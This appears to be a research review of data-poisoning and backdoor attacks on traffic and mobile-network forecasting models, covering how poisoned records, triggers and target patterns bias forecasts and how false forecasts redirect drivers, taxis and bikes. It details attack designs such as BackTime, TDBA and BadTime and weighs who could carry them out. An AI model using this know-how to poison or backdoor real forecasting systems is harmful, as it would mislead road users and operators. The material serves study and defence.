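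Slight changes to six records were enough to bias the model's predictions. The boundary of a support vector machine depends only on records that lie on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side. Moving any other record slightly doesn't change the boundary, so an attacker who can identify the influential records needs to alter very few. The gradient attack stalled after a few steps because its formula gives a gradient of zero when no record lies exactly on the edge of the margin.

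The researchers also tried adding records instead of altering existing ones. Their method needed nine false records to reach the target, while an earlier method from other researchers needed only four. But those four lay far from the genuine data, and anomaly detectors caught them all. Counting poisoned records is therefore a poor way to compare attacks unless the records are equally hard to detect.

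This experiment shows precise control over a model's parameters. The researchers expected misclassified vehicles to affect traffic management, but they did not measure the effect. Two models with very different weights may still classify most vehicles the same way, particularly if the two features tend to rise and fall together.

The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues repeats the exercise with a support vector machine that used a vehicle's sideways speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead to predict whether it would change lanes on the US-101 highway. The weights on these two inputs were originally −7.64 and −13.34. Slightly altering four records made the weights equal. The gradient attack again slowed and stopped early.

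The main advance in the paper is a proof that the attack converges. Let G(x) be the squared distance between the current model and the target. Under the paper's assumptions, after k steps

G(x after k steps) ≤ (1 − σ/L)^k × G(x̄)

where σ is a lower bound on how sharply G curves as the data change, and L is an upper bound. If σ is a tenth of L, each step removes at least 10% of what remains, and less than 1% is left after 44 steps.

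The guarantee covers only attainable targets, meaning models that some permitted change to the data would produce, so small changes may not be enough to reach every model. It also assumes that σ is greater than zero, which implies that only one data set leads exactly to the target. Usually many do. In the stadium example, five delays determine only two parameters, so an attacker could change the delays in countless ways without moving the line. G is flat in those directions, so σ is zero. The attack may still converge, as it did in the lane-change test, but the theorem does not cover this case.

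### Poisoning a neural forecaster

The semi-derivative method assumes that each data set leads to one best model. Training a neural network on the same data can produce many different models, a case that Wang and colleagues leave to future research. Attacks on neural forecasters therefore use approximations.

In the most informative study, *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, Zheng and Li (2022) attacked models that forecast the load on a mobile phone network (text messages, calls and internet use). Their data don't describe vehicles, but the problem has the same form as forecasting taxi pickups or station entries, because the model learns from activity in each zone and time interval and predicts what comes next.

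Zheng and Li used Telecom Italia data from Milan and the province of Trentino, picking 100 small zones at random in each area. They trained one forecaster on all 100 zones and kept the last seven days for testing. In 20 of the zones, a separate attacker could alter all of that zone's training data, both the histories and the values that followed, by up to 20% of the difference between the zone's highest and lowest load. The attackers did not cooperate or see data from other zones.

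Each malicious zone first trained two substitute models on its own records. It then trained a substitute for one step on the altered data, measured the error on the clean data, and adjusted the alterations to increase that error. The single step approximates the inner level of the attacker's problem without retraining the whole model every time. At each step, the method also switched off the alterations to a random 80% of the records, to imitate how the operator would later mix the zone's false data with honest data from elsewhere.

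The attack aimed only to make the model less accurate, without using a trigger or targeting a particular false forecast. The table shows the mean absolute error on the test week for an LSTM, a neural network that reads a series step by step and retains information from earlier steps.

| Area and service | Error after clean training | Error after poisoning | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, texts | 0.322 | 0.481 | 49% |
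| Milan, calls | 0.163 | 0.273 | 67% |
| Milan, internet | 0.229 | 0.459 | 100% |
| Trentino, texts | 0.714 | 1.084 | 52% |
| Trentino, calls | 0.370 | 0.530 | 43% |
| Trentino, internet | 0.867 | 1.520 | 75% |

Zheng and Li emphasise the mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight. By that measure, the LSTM's error grew by 66% to 240%. A second network, with a convolutional layer in front of the LSTM, was less affected in five of the six cases, with increases as low as 28%. The exception was Trentino's text messages, where the second network's error grew by 152% and the LSTM's by 79%. Random noise of the same maximum size did less damage than the calculated changes, and the error grew as the attack involved more zones or larger changes.

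These errors are serious, but producing them required falsifying the entire training history of a fifth of the zones, which is far more than a few records. An outsider with fake phones would struggle to do this, because genuine reports from the same road would dilute the false ones. The set-up better fits a transport operator that is the only source of data for its stations or districts. It could alter a whole channel, although anyone who compared the figures with its accounts might notice a change of up to 20% of the range.

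The study's abstract also mentions errors more than 10⁸ times as large as before, but these come from a separate test of federated learning, not from data poisoning. In federated learning, each participant trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a central server. The attackers sent false changes, multiplied by a factor of 1,000 or more. This attack, called model poisoning, requires no false traffic records.

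In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2024), Zhang, Fang and colleagues attacked forecasts of mobile network load with fake base stations that send false model updates. They argue that adding fake stations takes far fewer resources than taking over genuine ones, which earlier work had assumed an attacker could do. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024), Garg, Jönsson and colleagues applied model poisoning to road traffic, but the model they attacked predicts the path of an individual vehicle. One of their attacks uses no trigger and aims to degrade the shared model with updates that look harmless.

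Other papers described as "poisoning" research leave the training data unchanged and perturb the model's inputs at test time. *Breaking Boundaries* (Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for changes to the inputs of a mobile network forecaster already trained on normal data. The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues likewise lists *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) among attacks that poison traffic data. That study perturbs sensor readings as they enter a road-traffic forecaster, and reports that accuracy fell by up to about 47% even at neighbouring sensors.

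No one appears to have published measurements of untriggered data poisoning in forecasting models for taxi, bike-sharing or public transport demand. The mobile network results make it plausible that these models are vulnerable, but the percentages cannot be assumed to apply, because phone use and taxi demand may differ in how regular they are, how much neighbouring zones resemble each other, and how many genuine records make up each count.

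### What the attacker has to know

Both papers on semi-derivatives assume that the attacker knows the model and every training record. Wang and colleagues concede that this assumption "may be unrealistic for many scenarios" but defend it as a way to find the worst case. It matters more here than in many other attacks because a record's leverage depends on the whole data set. An attacker who knows only one record cannot tell whether it lies at the edge of the data or in the middle.

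Attackers without full knowledge of the target model can design the poison on a substitute. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) gives a formal upper bound on how much of the damage can carry over to the real model. Zheng and Li tested the idea by giving malicious zones a different type of network from the operator's LSTM. On Milan's text-message data, poison designed on the different network raised the LSTM's squared error from 0.317 to 0.613, compared with 0.580 for poison designed on an LSTM. For calls and internet use, the mismatch weakened the attack, but the squared error still more than doubled. Both networks contained an LSTM, though, so the results may not hold for a transformer or graph-based model, which a road authority might use. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) cites a study of this question in road forecasting, *Transferability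 in data poisoning attacks on spatiotemporal traffic forecasting models*.

The main semi-derivative attacks also require the attacker to have access to existing records in order to alter them. Fake phones don't provide that access, so the version with nine false additions is a better guide to what an outsider could attempt.

Someone who sends false reports day by day faces a further obstacle because they do not know what data will arrive later. In the experiments, the attacker has the complete data set and can choose the best records to change. If the stadium archive eventually runs from minute 0 to minute 8, the record at minute 4 ends up in the middle of the line instead of at the end, and adding 2 minutes to it leaves the slope unchanged and raises the next forecast by only 0.2 minutes. An insider who edits the archive just before training does not have this problem.

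## Can a neural forecaster be trained to give a false forecast on cue?

Poisoning that makes every forecast worse also raises the model's average error, which the operator may notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because it alters the forecast only when a chosen pattern appears in the input. Researchers have planted backdoors in neural networks that forecast Californian traffic, but their effectiveness depends heavily on the type of network.

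### How the model learns the link

Suppose a road sensor usually counts about 100 vehicles every five minutes. An attacker overwrites four consecutive counts in the archive with 104, 97, 106 and 99, which serve as the trigger. The attacker overwrites the next seven counts with the target pattern, a hump that climbs to 160 and falls back to 100. They then repeat the trigger and target pattern at many other times.

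When the trainer cuts the archive into windows, some have the trigger at the end of the input history and the hump in the values to be predicted. A model can reduce its error on these windows by forecasting a hump whenever the trigger appears. It still learns normal traffic patterns from the windows that the attacker leaves alone. Once the model is in use, the attacker puts the trigger into the live counts, and the model predicts a surge of traffic that doesn't happen. The published attacks add the hump to whatever level the traffic has just reached, so it can start from 20 vehicles at night or 200 in the rush hour.

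Obioma and colleagues prove how far the forecast moves if the model minimises its squared error perfectly. Let X be the history, T = 1 mean that X contains the trigger, Y₀ be what would have followed naturally, and Δ be the attacker's change to it. Then

f*(X, 1) − E[Y₀ | X, T = 1] = E[Δ | X, T = 1]

where f* is the best possible forecaster and E means an average. The left side is the gap between the triggered forecast and an honest one. The right side is the average change that the attacker made after such a history. If the attacker always added 60 vehicles, the forecast rises by 60. If the attacker varied the additions at random around 60, the variations cancel out and the forecast still rises by 60.

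A good trigger is therefore rare in honest data. If genuine traffic produces the same four counts as often as the attacker does, half of the matching windows have an honest answer, and the forecast rises by only 30. A model trained on absolute error forecasts the median, so it would barely respond until the poisoned windows outnumbered the honest ones. The networks in the main experiments used a penalty that treats small errors like squared error and large ones like absolute error, so the equation is only a rough guide to them.

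### One edit enters dozens of windows

If the history and the forecast are each 12 steps long, a window covers 24 readings. An altered stretch of 12 steps then overlaps 35 windows (L + H + k − 1). These windows start at any of the 23 steps before the stretch or any of the 12 steps within it.

Most of these windows contain only part of the attack. In the usual experiments the trigger is 4 steps long and the target pattern 7, so one event alters 11 readings and affects 34 windows. Only one window has the whole trigger in its history and the whole target pattern in its answer. In six more, the trigger is complete but between one and six steps of the target pattern are in the history instead of the answer. From the remaining windows, the model learns the link between trigger and target weakly or not at all.

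The usual "3% poisoning rate" also involves more tampering than it seems to. Researchers typically start events at 3% of the time steps and attack 30% of the channels. In a training series of 10,000 steps, that means 300 events. If none overlap, they alter 3,300 readings in each attacked channel, which is a third of its history. Across all attacked channels, that comes to about a tenth of the whole table. If the events fell at random, about 65% of an attacked channel's windows would contain at least one false reading.

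### BackTime

*Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BackTime, published in 2024, as the first backdoor attack on models that forecast many channels at once. Earlier backdoors for time series targeted classifiers, which sort a series into categories rather than predict how it continues.

The attacker first trains a substitute forecaster on the clean data and poisons the times when its forecasts are poor, presumably because the model has learned no strong pattern there for the attack to override. Both Liu and colleagues and Obioma and colleagues describe the rule this way, while *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as picking times when the model's forecast already resembles the target pattern. The attacker also selects a subset of channels. At each poisoning time, the trigger occupies the last few steps before the forecast begins, and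 the target pattern follows immediately, at the same moment in every attacked channel.

A small neural network generates the trigger from recent traffic. In simplified form, its calculation is

trigger = D × tanh(A · X · W)

where X holds the attacked channels' readings just before the trigger, A records how closely those channels resemble each other, and W contains the weights that the network learns. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the trigger never departs by more than D from the last ordinary reading. The use of A reflects an assumption that a trigger effective on one road will also work on roads with similar traffic. A separate penalty keeps the trigger's fluctuations close to those of normal data.

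To learn W, the attacker alternates between training the substitute on the poisoned data and adjusting the trigger so that the substitute's forecasts move closer to the target pattern. An attacker biasing a simpler model faces the same two-level problem. BackTime weights each window according to how much of the attack it contains, so that the many windows with only a fragment of it don't outweigh the few useful ones.

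The attack can make forecasts match the attacker's target about as closely as they match real traffic on ordinary inputs. When Obioma and colleagues poisoned PEMS03 and then supplied the trigger, the forecasts missed the attacker's target by 17.5 vehicles on average. The same models missed the true traffic by 19.1 vehicles on ordinary inputs. The two errors were 24.7 and 23.7 vehicles on PEMS04, and 21.6 and 20.8 on PEMS08.

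### Delaying the false pattern

With BackTime, the false pattern has to start as soon as the trigger ends, in every attacked channel at once. Liu and colleagues designed TDBA (temporally decoupled backdoor attack) to remove this restriction. In their example, an attacker places triggers around six in the evening to worsen congestion on a main highway an hour later. The false congestion should appear half an hour after the trigger on the side roads that drivers would use as a detour, and two and a half hours after it around metro stations.

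For this to work, the trigger has to carry information about the delay. TDBA gives the trigger generator a bell curve for each channel, centred on the step where the target pattern should start:

weight of step d ∝ exp(−(d − delay)² / 2σ²)

With σ set to 1, a step next to the right one gets about 61% of the right step's weight. The generator learns more easily from this curve than from a single correct answer because the curve also gives weight to positions that are nearly right. When Liu and colleagues removed the curve in a test on PEMS03, the average distance between the triggered forecast and the target rose from 16.9 to 30.6 vehicles.

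One version of TDBA adapts BackTime's generator. The other works backwards from a future that contains the false pattern to produce a trigger that might have preceded it. The first version came closer to the target than BackTime on all three traffic datasets, with errors of 17.2 vehicles against 22.0 on PEMS03, 27.9 against 30.8 on PEMS04, and 17.5 against 25.1 on PEMS08. However, the test favours TDBA because it required a random delay for each channel, and a BackTime generator can learn only one delay for all channels.

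The experiments also use much shorter delays than the two and a half hours in the rush-hour scenario. The models forecast 12 five-minute steps and the target pattern lasts 7, so the pattern can start at most 5 steps, or 25 minutes, after the trigger. The longer delay would require a model that forecasts much further ahead.

### Forecasts of hundreds of steps

Xiang and colleagues used BadTime to attack such models, with forecasts of up to 720 steps. They tested it on electricity, weather and exchange-rate data, not on traffic, where 720 steps at five-minute intervals would cover two and a half days.

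A short trigger tends to lose its influence over a long forecast. BadTime counters this by placing pieces of the trigger in channels that help predict the target channel. A small neural network scores each channel's influence, and the attacker then finds the delay at which each chosen channel correlates most closely with the target. On a road network, for example, a queue at one junction might predict a queue at the next ten minutes later, so the attacker would put the trigger in the first junction's data ten minutes ahead.

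BadTime also mixes two kinds of poisoned window. In 30% of them, the true continuation already resembles the target pattern, so the model can learn the false forecast easily. In the other 70%, the true continuation is as different from the target pattern as possible, so the model must rely on the trigger because nothing else in the history predicts that pattern. Xiang and colleagues found that a mixture worked better than either kind alone.

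In the 720-step test on electricity transformer data, the triggered forecasts were 41% closer to the target than BackTime's. Across 42 combinations of dataset and model with 96-step forecasts, they were 57% closer on average, while the error on clean inputs rose by only 0.7%.

These results assume an attacker who controls the training as well as the data. The victim sends its data to an outside company, which poisons them, changes the training objective to give the backdoor more weight, and adjusts the trigger as the model learns. Xiang and colleagues also tuned two of the settings for each combination by watching the training. Someone who can only falsify traffic records has no control over the training, so BadTime doesn't show that poisoned data alone can control a forecast of 720 steps.

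### Other ways to choose channels and times

Two more attacks from 2026 use the same basic method but select the records to poison differently. DEBA-MTS uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. It poisons the channels and time periods that the autoencoder reconstructs with a characteristic level of error, using one fixed trigger and BackTime's target pattern. IFBA selects channels by how consistently they fluctuate at different frequencies, and uses a recurrent network to generate triggers that fit the surrounding data.

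Obioma and colleagues tested DEBA-MTS and IFBA on FEDformer, a transformer forecaster. On PEMS03, the implanted effect (the success rate with the trigger minus the rate without it) was 0.795 for DEBA-MTS and 0.639 for IFBA, compared with 0.806 for BackTime. More elaborate selection didn't make the backdoor stronger in this test. The researchers rebuilt IFBA from the published algorithm, so the original code might do better.

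### An independent test on undefended models

Obioma and colleagues needed these figures as a baseline for their defence, SafeTime, which they compare with an earlier defence from *TimeGuard* (2026). Their tests are useful because they apply the same measure to attacks from several groups. They trained six types of forecaster on each of five poisoned datasets, three of them from PEMS, with 30% of the channels attacked.

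The attack success rate is the share of triggered forecasts that are closer to the attacker's target than to the actual outcome. This is a lenient test. If 100 vehicles pass and the target is 160, a forecast of 135 counts as a success because it is 25 from the target and 35 from the true count. Some forecasts land closer to the target by chance, so the rate without the trigger is needed for comparison.

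| Attack and data | Success with trigger | Success without trigger | Implanted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime, PEMS03 | 0.787 | 0.182 | 0.605 |
| BackTime, PEMS04 | 0.707 | 0.206 | 0.501 |
| BackTime, PEMS08 | 0.746 | 0.217 | 0.529 |
| BackTime, all five datasets | 0.795 | 0.151 | 0.644 |
| TDBA, PEMS03 | 0.614 | 0.373 | 0.241 |
| TDBA, PEMS04 | 0.533 | 0.337 | 0.196 |
| TDBA, PEMS08 | 0.546 | 0.360 | 0.186 |
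| TDBA, all five datasets | 0.540 | 0.355 | 0.185 |

BackTime worked better on weather and electricity data than on traffic, where its implanted effect averaged 0.545. TDBA was much weaker on all five datasets, although Liu and colleagues had found it stronger than BackTime. They had used a different measure, counting how close the triggered forecasts came to a delayed target without subtracting anything for forecasts that would have been close anyway.

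The averages also combine very different results for different models. BackTime's implanted effect across the five datasets was 0.709 for PatchTST but only 0.112 for Informer, although both are transformers. DEBA-MTS had an effect on PatchTST of 0.579 with PEMS03 but −0.022 with PEMS04, where the trigger made success slightly less likely. Obioma and colleagues prepared a separate BackTime poison for each type of model, so an attacker who guessed the wrong type might do worse.

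Poisoning also made ordinary forecasts somewhat less accurate. Models trained on clean data had errors 10.7% lower on average than models poisoned with BackTime, and 6.0% lower than those poisoned with TDBA. Much of the BackTime difference came from the electricity data, where poisoning raised the average error from 369 to 611. An operator might notice a change that large, but one who has only the poisoned archive has no clean model to compare with.

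### Models trained on clean data respond too

A trigger changes the recent history, and any good forecaster's output depends on recent history. Some of the apparent success may therefore not be due to poisoning. Obioma and colleagues gave the same triggers to models trained only on clean data to measure this effect.

The BackTime trigger raised the success rate of these clean models by 0.115, and the TDBA trigger raised it by 0.207. In poisoned models, the BackTime trigger raised it by 0.644, so poisoning seems to have added about 0.53. The TDBA trigger raised it by 0.185 in poisoned models, slightly less than in clean ones, so on average there is no sign that TDBA's poisoning made models more sensitive to its trigger.

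Even without a trigger, the TDBA-poisoned models' forecasts were closer to the target than to the truth 35.5% of the time, compared with 28.2% for clean models. The poisoning seems to have pulled forecasts towards the target in general, which is more like an ordinary bias than a backdoor.

These controls are averages over all five datasets, so they can't be subtracted directly from the traffic figures, but one test on PEMS03 is consistent with them. It used a smooth variant of the BackTime trigger on 10% of the channels, with events at 1% of the time steps. The success rate was 0.615 for the poisoned model with the trigger, 0.321 for a clean model with the same trigger, and 0.134 for the poisoned model without it.

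An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests why this happens. As a simple alternative to learning a trigger, they searched the archive for real traffic that resembled the target pattern and copied the readings that came before it. On PEMS03, forecasts after this copied trigger were 18.6 vehicles from the target, compared with the 22.0 they measured for BackTime. Readings that usually precede a surge are good evidence that one is coming. But the method failed badly on PEMS04, where forecasts were 38.5 vehicles from the target.

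Obioma and colleagues also removed the planted triggers from the poisoned PEMS03 data but left the false target patterns. The trigger still worked, though its implanted effect fell from 0.806 to 0.745. When they kept the triggers but staggered the events, so that the attacked channels no longer changed together, the effect fell to 0.083. This may be because the model had mainly learned what follows a sudden movement in about a hundred channels at once, and the trigger was enough to imitate the start of one. If so, the trigger is less like a secret password than backdoor triggers are usually described as being.

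### Who could plant one?

To plant and use a backdoor, an attacker has to alter stored historical data, know the clean series well enough to design the trigger, and later put that trigger into the live data. For the full effect, the attacker also has to change many channels at the same moments. The published experiments used archived benchmark data, so they don't test any particular route of access. The routes described below are inferred from who handles the records.

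The most obvious attacker is an insider or intruder with access to a central database, who can read the clean series and synchronise edits across channels. If the same system carries the live feed, they can also place the trigger. A company that resells traffic data has similar power over its customers' copy, which it could alter without touching the original archive. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of situation, in which organisations train private models on public or purchased data.

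A transport operator or taxi company may control only its own channels, but it controls both their history and their live values. In tests of BackTime on FEDformer, poisoning a single channel implanted an effect in it that averaged 0.239 on PEMS03, 0.130 on PEMS04 and 0.281 on PEMS08. That might be enough for a company that wants to inflate demand forecasts for one district occasionally, though nobody seems to have tested a backdoor on taxi or station data.

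Someone who tampers with a roadside sensor would have a harder time, because they have to falsify the readings in real time. A day has 288 five-minute steps, so starting events at 3% of them means eight or nine a day. If each event lasts 55 minutes and none overlap, the sensor would report false values for about eight hours a day. A 1% rate still means about three events a day. On PEMS03, that lower rate gave an effect of 0.681, but only with 107 sensors attacked. When Obioma and colleagues also reduced the channels to 10%, the effect of the standard trigger dropped to 0.113.

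Fake phones are poorly suited to this attack because the attacker usually can't see the archive that a navigation company trains on, and on any busy road, genuine reports would dilute a trigger made of small, exact changes. On an empty road, the attacker could set the recorded speed, but would have to do so for weeks without the company removing the reports. False satellite signals and handcarts full of phones offer even less control over exact values.

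Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could create the live trigger by controlling real traffic at a junction, in which case every sensor would be reporting accurately. Making real cars reproduce a pattern of counts over four consecutive time steps would be difficult, and the paper doesn't attempt it.

Anyone who can write to the live feed could more simply skip the poisoning and falsify the input of a clean model. The control experiment gives a rough idea of what they would lose. Poisoning with BackTime made triggered forecasts much more likely to follow the target, while poisoning with TDBA had no measurable benefit on average. The extra work of BackTime could therefore be worthwhile for someone who wants to cause a specific false forecast repeatedly with small changes to the input.

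## Do false forecasts change where people drive and where vehicles are sent?

A false forecast affects traffic only if drivers or dispatchers act on it. The harm depends on which road's forecast is wrong and whether it is too high or too low, so two forecasts with the same average error can have opposite effects on total travel time. Drivers can't tell whether a wrong forecast comes from a poisoned model or a falsified live input, so evidence about either is useful here.

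### How drivers divide between two routes

Transport researchers predict route choice with user equilibrium, the state in which no driver can save time by switching route. Suppose 1,500 vehicles cross a city each morning on one of two routes. Route 1 takes 10 + x/100 minutes and route 2 takes 15 + x/100 minutes, where x is the number of vehicles on that route. With accurate information, 1,000 drivers take route 1 and 500 take route 2. Every trip then takes 20 minutes, for a total of 30,000 vehicle-minutes.

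If a poisoned model understates the travel time on route 1 by 4 minutes, drivers move to route 1 until the two forecasts match, with 1,200 vehicles on route 1 and 300 on route 2. The app then predicts 18 minutes for either route, but route 1 takes 22. If the model instead overstates the time on route 1 by 4 minutes, only 800 drivers use it, and they arrive 4 minutes sooner than the app predicted.

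| Forecast for route 1 | Vehicles on route 1 | Vehicles on route 2 | True minutes, route 1 | True minutes, route 2 | Total vehicle-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes too low | 1,200 | 300 | 22 | 18 | 31,800 |
| Accurate | 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 20 | 30,000 |
| 4 minutes too high | 800 | 700 | 18 | 22 | 29,800 |
| 10 minutes too high | 500 | 1,000 | 15 | 25 | 32,500 |
| Road shown as closed | 0 | 1,500 | – | 30 | 45,000 |

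Oddly, the third row has a lower total than the accurate forecast. Drivers who join route 1 consider their own 20 minutes but not the hundredth of a minute that they add to each of the 1,000 other trips, which comes to 10 minutes. On route 2 they would add only 5. Left to themselves, drivers therefore overuse route 1, and a small false delay discourages some of them. If b is the number of false minutes added to route 1, and is negative when the forecast is too low, then

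total = 29,687.5 + 50 (b − 2.5)²

for any b between −10 and 20. The total is lowest at 2.5 false minutes, and returns to 30,000 at 5.

A modest false jam may therefore do little more than shift delay from some drivers to others. In the third row, the 800 drivers on route 1 each save 2 minutes and the 700 on route 2 each lose 2. This would suit an attacker who wants a clear road, and an operator who monitored only the city's average travel time would see nothing wrong. Hidden congestion is more likely to raise total travel time, because it draws extra cars onto a road that already has too many. A false 4-minute delay on route 2 has the same effect, since it also puts 1,200 vehicles on route 1 and 300 on route 2. The effect on the total depends on whether the forecast pushes traffic towards the overused road or away from it. Mean absolute error cannot distinguish these cases because it ignores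 the direction of the error.

### Poisoned equilibrium

Pan and Zhu (2022), in *On Poisoned Wardrop Equilibrium in Congestion Games*, extend this reasoning to whole road networks. Wardrop equilibrium is another name for user equilibrium. Pan and Zhu use "poisoning" broadly, to mean falsifying traffic conditions and demand predictions, and they do not retrain any forecasting model.

Let q_e be the number of vehicles on road e and ℓ_e(q_e) the time that each of them needs. The total travel time is

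S(q) = Σ q_e ℓ_e(q_e)

The system optimum is the set of flows that minimizes S, which drivers would reach only by cooperating. The poisoned price of anarchy is S at the equilibrium drivers reach with false information, divided by S at the system optimum with accurate information. In the two-route example, S at the optimum is 29,687.5 vehicle-minutes. The ratio is 1.01 with an accurate forecast, 1.07 when the forecast for route 1 is 4 minutes too low, and 1.004 when it is 4 minutes too high.

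The attacker in this theory has two tools. One reassigns a share of the reported traffic from one road to another, and the other reassigns a share of the predicted trips from one pair of origin and destination to another. Neither changes the overall number of vehicles, so a check on the totals finds nothing. The attacker minimises

½ (‖Φ_θ − I‖² + ‖Φ_d − I‖²) − γ × (poisoned price of anarchy)

where the matrices Φ_θ and Φ_d describe the falsified traffic and the falsified demand, and I is the matrix that leaves the data as they are. The first part grows with the square of the falsification and represents the need for stealth. The number γ sets how much the attacker cares about disruption by comparison. The problem has two levels, like the search for the best poison, but the inner level is now a population of drivers choosing routes.

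Pan and Zhu prove that, under their assumptions, the equilibrium changes continuously with the falsified data, so a tiny falsification cannot cause a sudden, large shift in traffic. In the two-route example, traffic also shifts gradually, with 50 vehicles changing routes for each false minute. If the roads were wider and 100 extra vehicles added only half a minute, each false minute would move 100 vehicles, because more drivers would have to switch routes before the two forecasts matched again.

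An attacker who doesn't know the network's equations can learn by trial and error, by changing the data slightly, observing the total travel time and adjusting. Pan and Zhu simulated this on a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 76 road links. For a month, 34,200 people a day had to get from four danger areas to ten shelters. The travel time on each link followed a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads:

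time = free-flow time × (1 + α (vehicles / capacity)^β)

Engineers usually set α to 0.15 and β to 4. A road then takes 15% longer to drive at capacity than when empty, and 3.4 times as long at twice its capacity. Badly distributed traffic therefore causes much more delay than in the two-route example, where delay rises linearly with traffic.

After 15 days, the total travel time was more than four times the optimum, and from day 20 it settled at about 3.6 times. Four links carried far more traffic than their capacity. Even with honest information, drivers would not have reached the optimum. For the usual β of 4, the total travel time of selfish but well-informed drivers is at most about 2.15 times the optimum. If Pan and Zhu used β = 4, the attack made the total at least two-thirds higher than it would have been with honest information.

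This is close to a worst case because the attacker sees the total travel time after every attempt, drivers settle into a new equilibrium between attempts, everyone believes the false information, and nobody corrects it for a month. The attacker can also redirect demand between shelters, so some of the extra delay may come from changed destinations rather than bad routes. The case study reports the delay but not how much the attacker falsified to cause it, so the attack is hard to compare with one that uses a few dozen fake phones.

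### False data in other simulated cities

In *Sybil Attack Resilient Traffic Networks*, Shoukry, Mishra and colleagues used real traffic data from Bologna to simulate cars that report their neighbours as well as themselves. One malicious car on a free-flowing highway reports a low speed and several ghost cars around it. The attacker then uses the ghosts' identities to report more ghosts, until a long line of slow cars seems to fill the road. The traffic controller diverts honest cars onto side roads, where they create a real jam.

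In some cases, the defence the researchers tested cut the average travel time during an attack from about an hour to a few minutes, so the undefended attack must have been very disruptive in those cases. But in their set-up, a central controller steers the cars and accepts their reports about each other, whereas today's navigation apps rely mainly on each phone's own position. The simulation of Ingolstadt by Söderhäll and colleagues is closer to an ordinary app, and the clearest effects there were local.

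Yu and colleagues consider a planner who assigns routes to minimise everyone's total travel time. The planner must account for background traffic f, but sees only f + a, where a is the attacker's change. Suppose a road has a capacity of 1,000 vehicles and already carries 600, but the attacker makes it look like 300. If the planner sends another 600, the planner expects the road to be at 90% of capacity, but it is at 120%. Delay grows with the fourth power of this ratio, so it is about 3.2 times what the planner expected. Central planning can therefore make a false figure more damaging, because individual drivers have no chance to reject it.

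Yu and colleagues illustrate their method on a model of Anaheim, California, with 416 junctions and 914 links. They also describe earlier work in which an attacker falsifies demand data to steer traffic onto chosen links. They think planning only for the worst attack leads to overcautious routing, which performs worse on days without an attack.

### Google's trial in ten cities

The simulations assume that drivers follow the advice they get. Google Research tested this on real roads in ten large US cities, in a trial that involved no attack and no false data. *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions* (*Nature Cities*, June 2026) reports the results, and Arora and Kreidieh (2026) explain the method in *The power of collaboration*. In each city the team picked about 100 road segments with recurring congestion and, for six months, alternated daily between normal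 and altered routing. On the altered days, Google Maps overstated the routing penalty for the chosen segments and preferred routes that avoided them. Under 2% of observed trips received a different recommendation.

Speeds on the chosen segments rose by a median of about 2%. Across all the affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at peak times. In Atlanta, the altered routes moved vehicles from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city, and traffic on each of those roads increased only slightly.

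*Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (EditorDavid, 2026) quotes a report by the news site SFGate that travel times fell by 0.7%. In cities such as Los Angeles, where the team targeted highways, highway speeds rose by about 4.6%. Arora and Kreidieh say that the alternative routes had similar travel times, although the headline suggests that drivers made a sacrifice.

Adding a penalty to a busy road in the routing calculation is mathematically the same as inventing a delay on it, so Google's trial is good evidence that the effect in the third row of the table is real. The size of the effect is also similar in the two-route example, though the example's numbers are invented and the match is partly luck. In that example, moving 30 vehicles (2% of them) from route 1 to route 2 makes route 1 faster by 1.5% and cuts the total by 0.4%. Moving 30 vehicles the other way would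 raise the total by 0.6%, but Google did not test a shift in that direction.

The trial also suggests that small changes have small effects. Google controlled the routing of every user and used years of traffic data to choose the segments, yet the gain was modest. An outsider who falsifies a few roads has much less control. But Google limited itself to alternatives that were about as fast, which an attacker would have no reason to do. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author, told SFGate that the team "only operated at the margin" because faster roads would eventually attract more drivers.

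### A closure that didn't exist

In an extreme case in September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and directed drivers onto a single-track country road. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the traffic paralysed three villages in Perthshire for a whole weekend and that some residents could not leave their homes. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) describes days of major traffic problems and attributes them to a software glitch.

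A false closure corresponds to the last row of the table, where everyone takes route 2 and the total rises by half. Traffic would fare much worse on a single-track road than on route 2, because cars going in opposite directions can pass each other only in certain places. The incident is better evidence of harm than any of the simulations, since real drivers followed the advice and people were stuck. It is weaker evidence about forecasts, because a poisoned forecaster predicts speeds and delays rather than closures. Drivers may accept a closure without question but doubt a forecast that the A9 will be 10 minutes slower than usual.

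### Taxis, bikes, buses and fares

Demand forecasts affect where companies send vehicles. The examples in this part are calculations based on how dispatch works, and none of the figures come from experiments with poisoned data.

Suppose 60 people an hour want a taxi in the north of a city and 60 in the south. The company has 100 taxis, each of which can serve one customer an hour, and it divides them in proportion to forecast demand. An accurate forecast sends 50 taxis to each side and leaves 10 people on each side without one. If poisoned data raise the northern forecast from 60 to 90, the company sends 60 taxis north and 40 south. Everyone in the north then gets a taxi, but 20 people in the south don't. All 100 taxis are still busy, so the company can't detect the problem from its revenue. As with a modest false jam, the attack shifts the burden without increasing it. Raising the northern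 forecast to 120 would send 67 taxis north, and 7 of them would find no customer. An attacker could get the same results by lowering the southern forecast instead.

If a bike-share company overestimates the morning demand at one station, its trucks deliver too many bikes there overnight. Other stations can then run short, and people who cycle to the full station have nowhere to leave their bikes.

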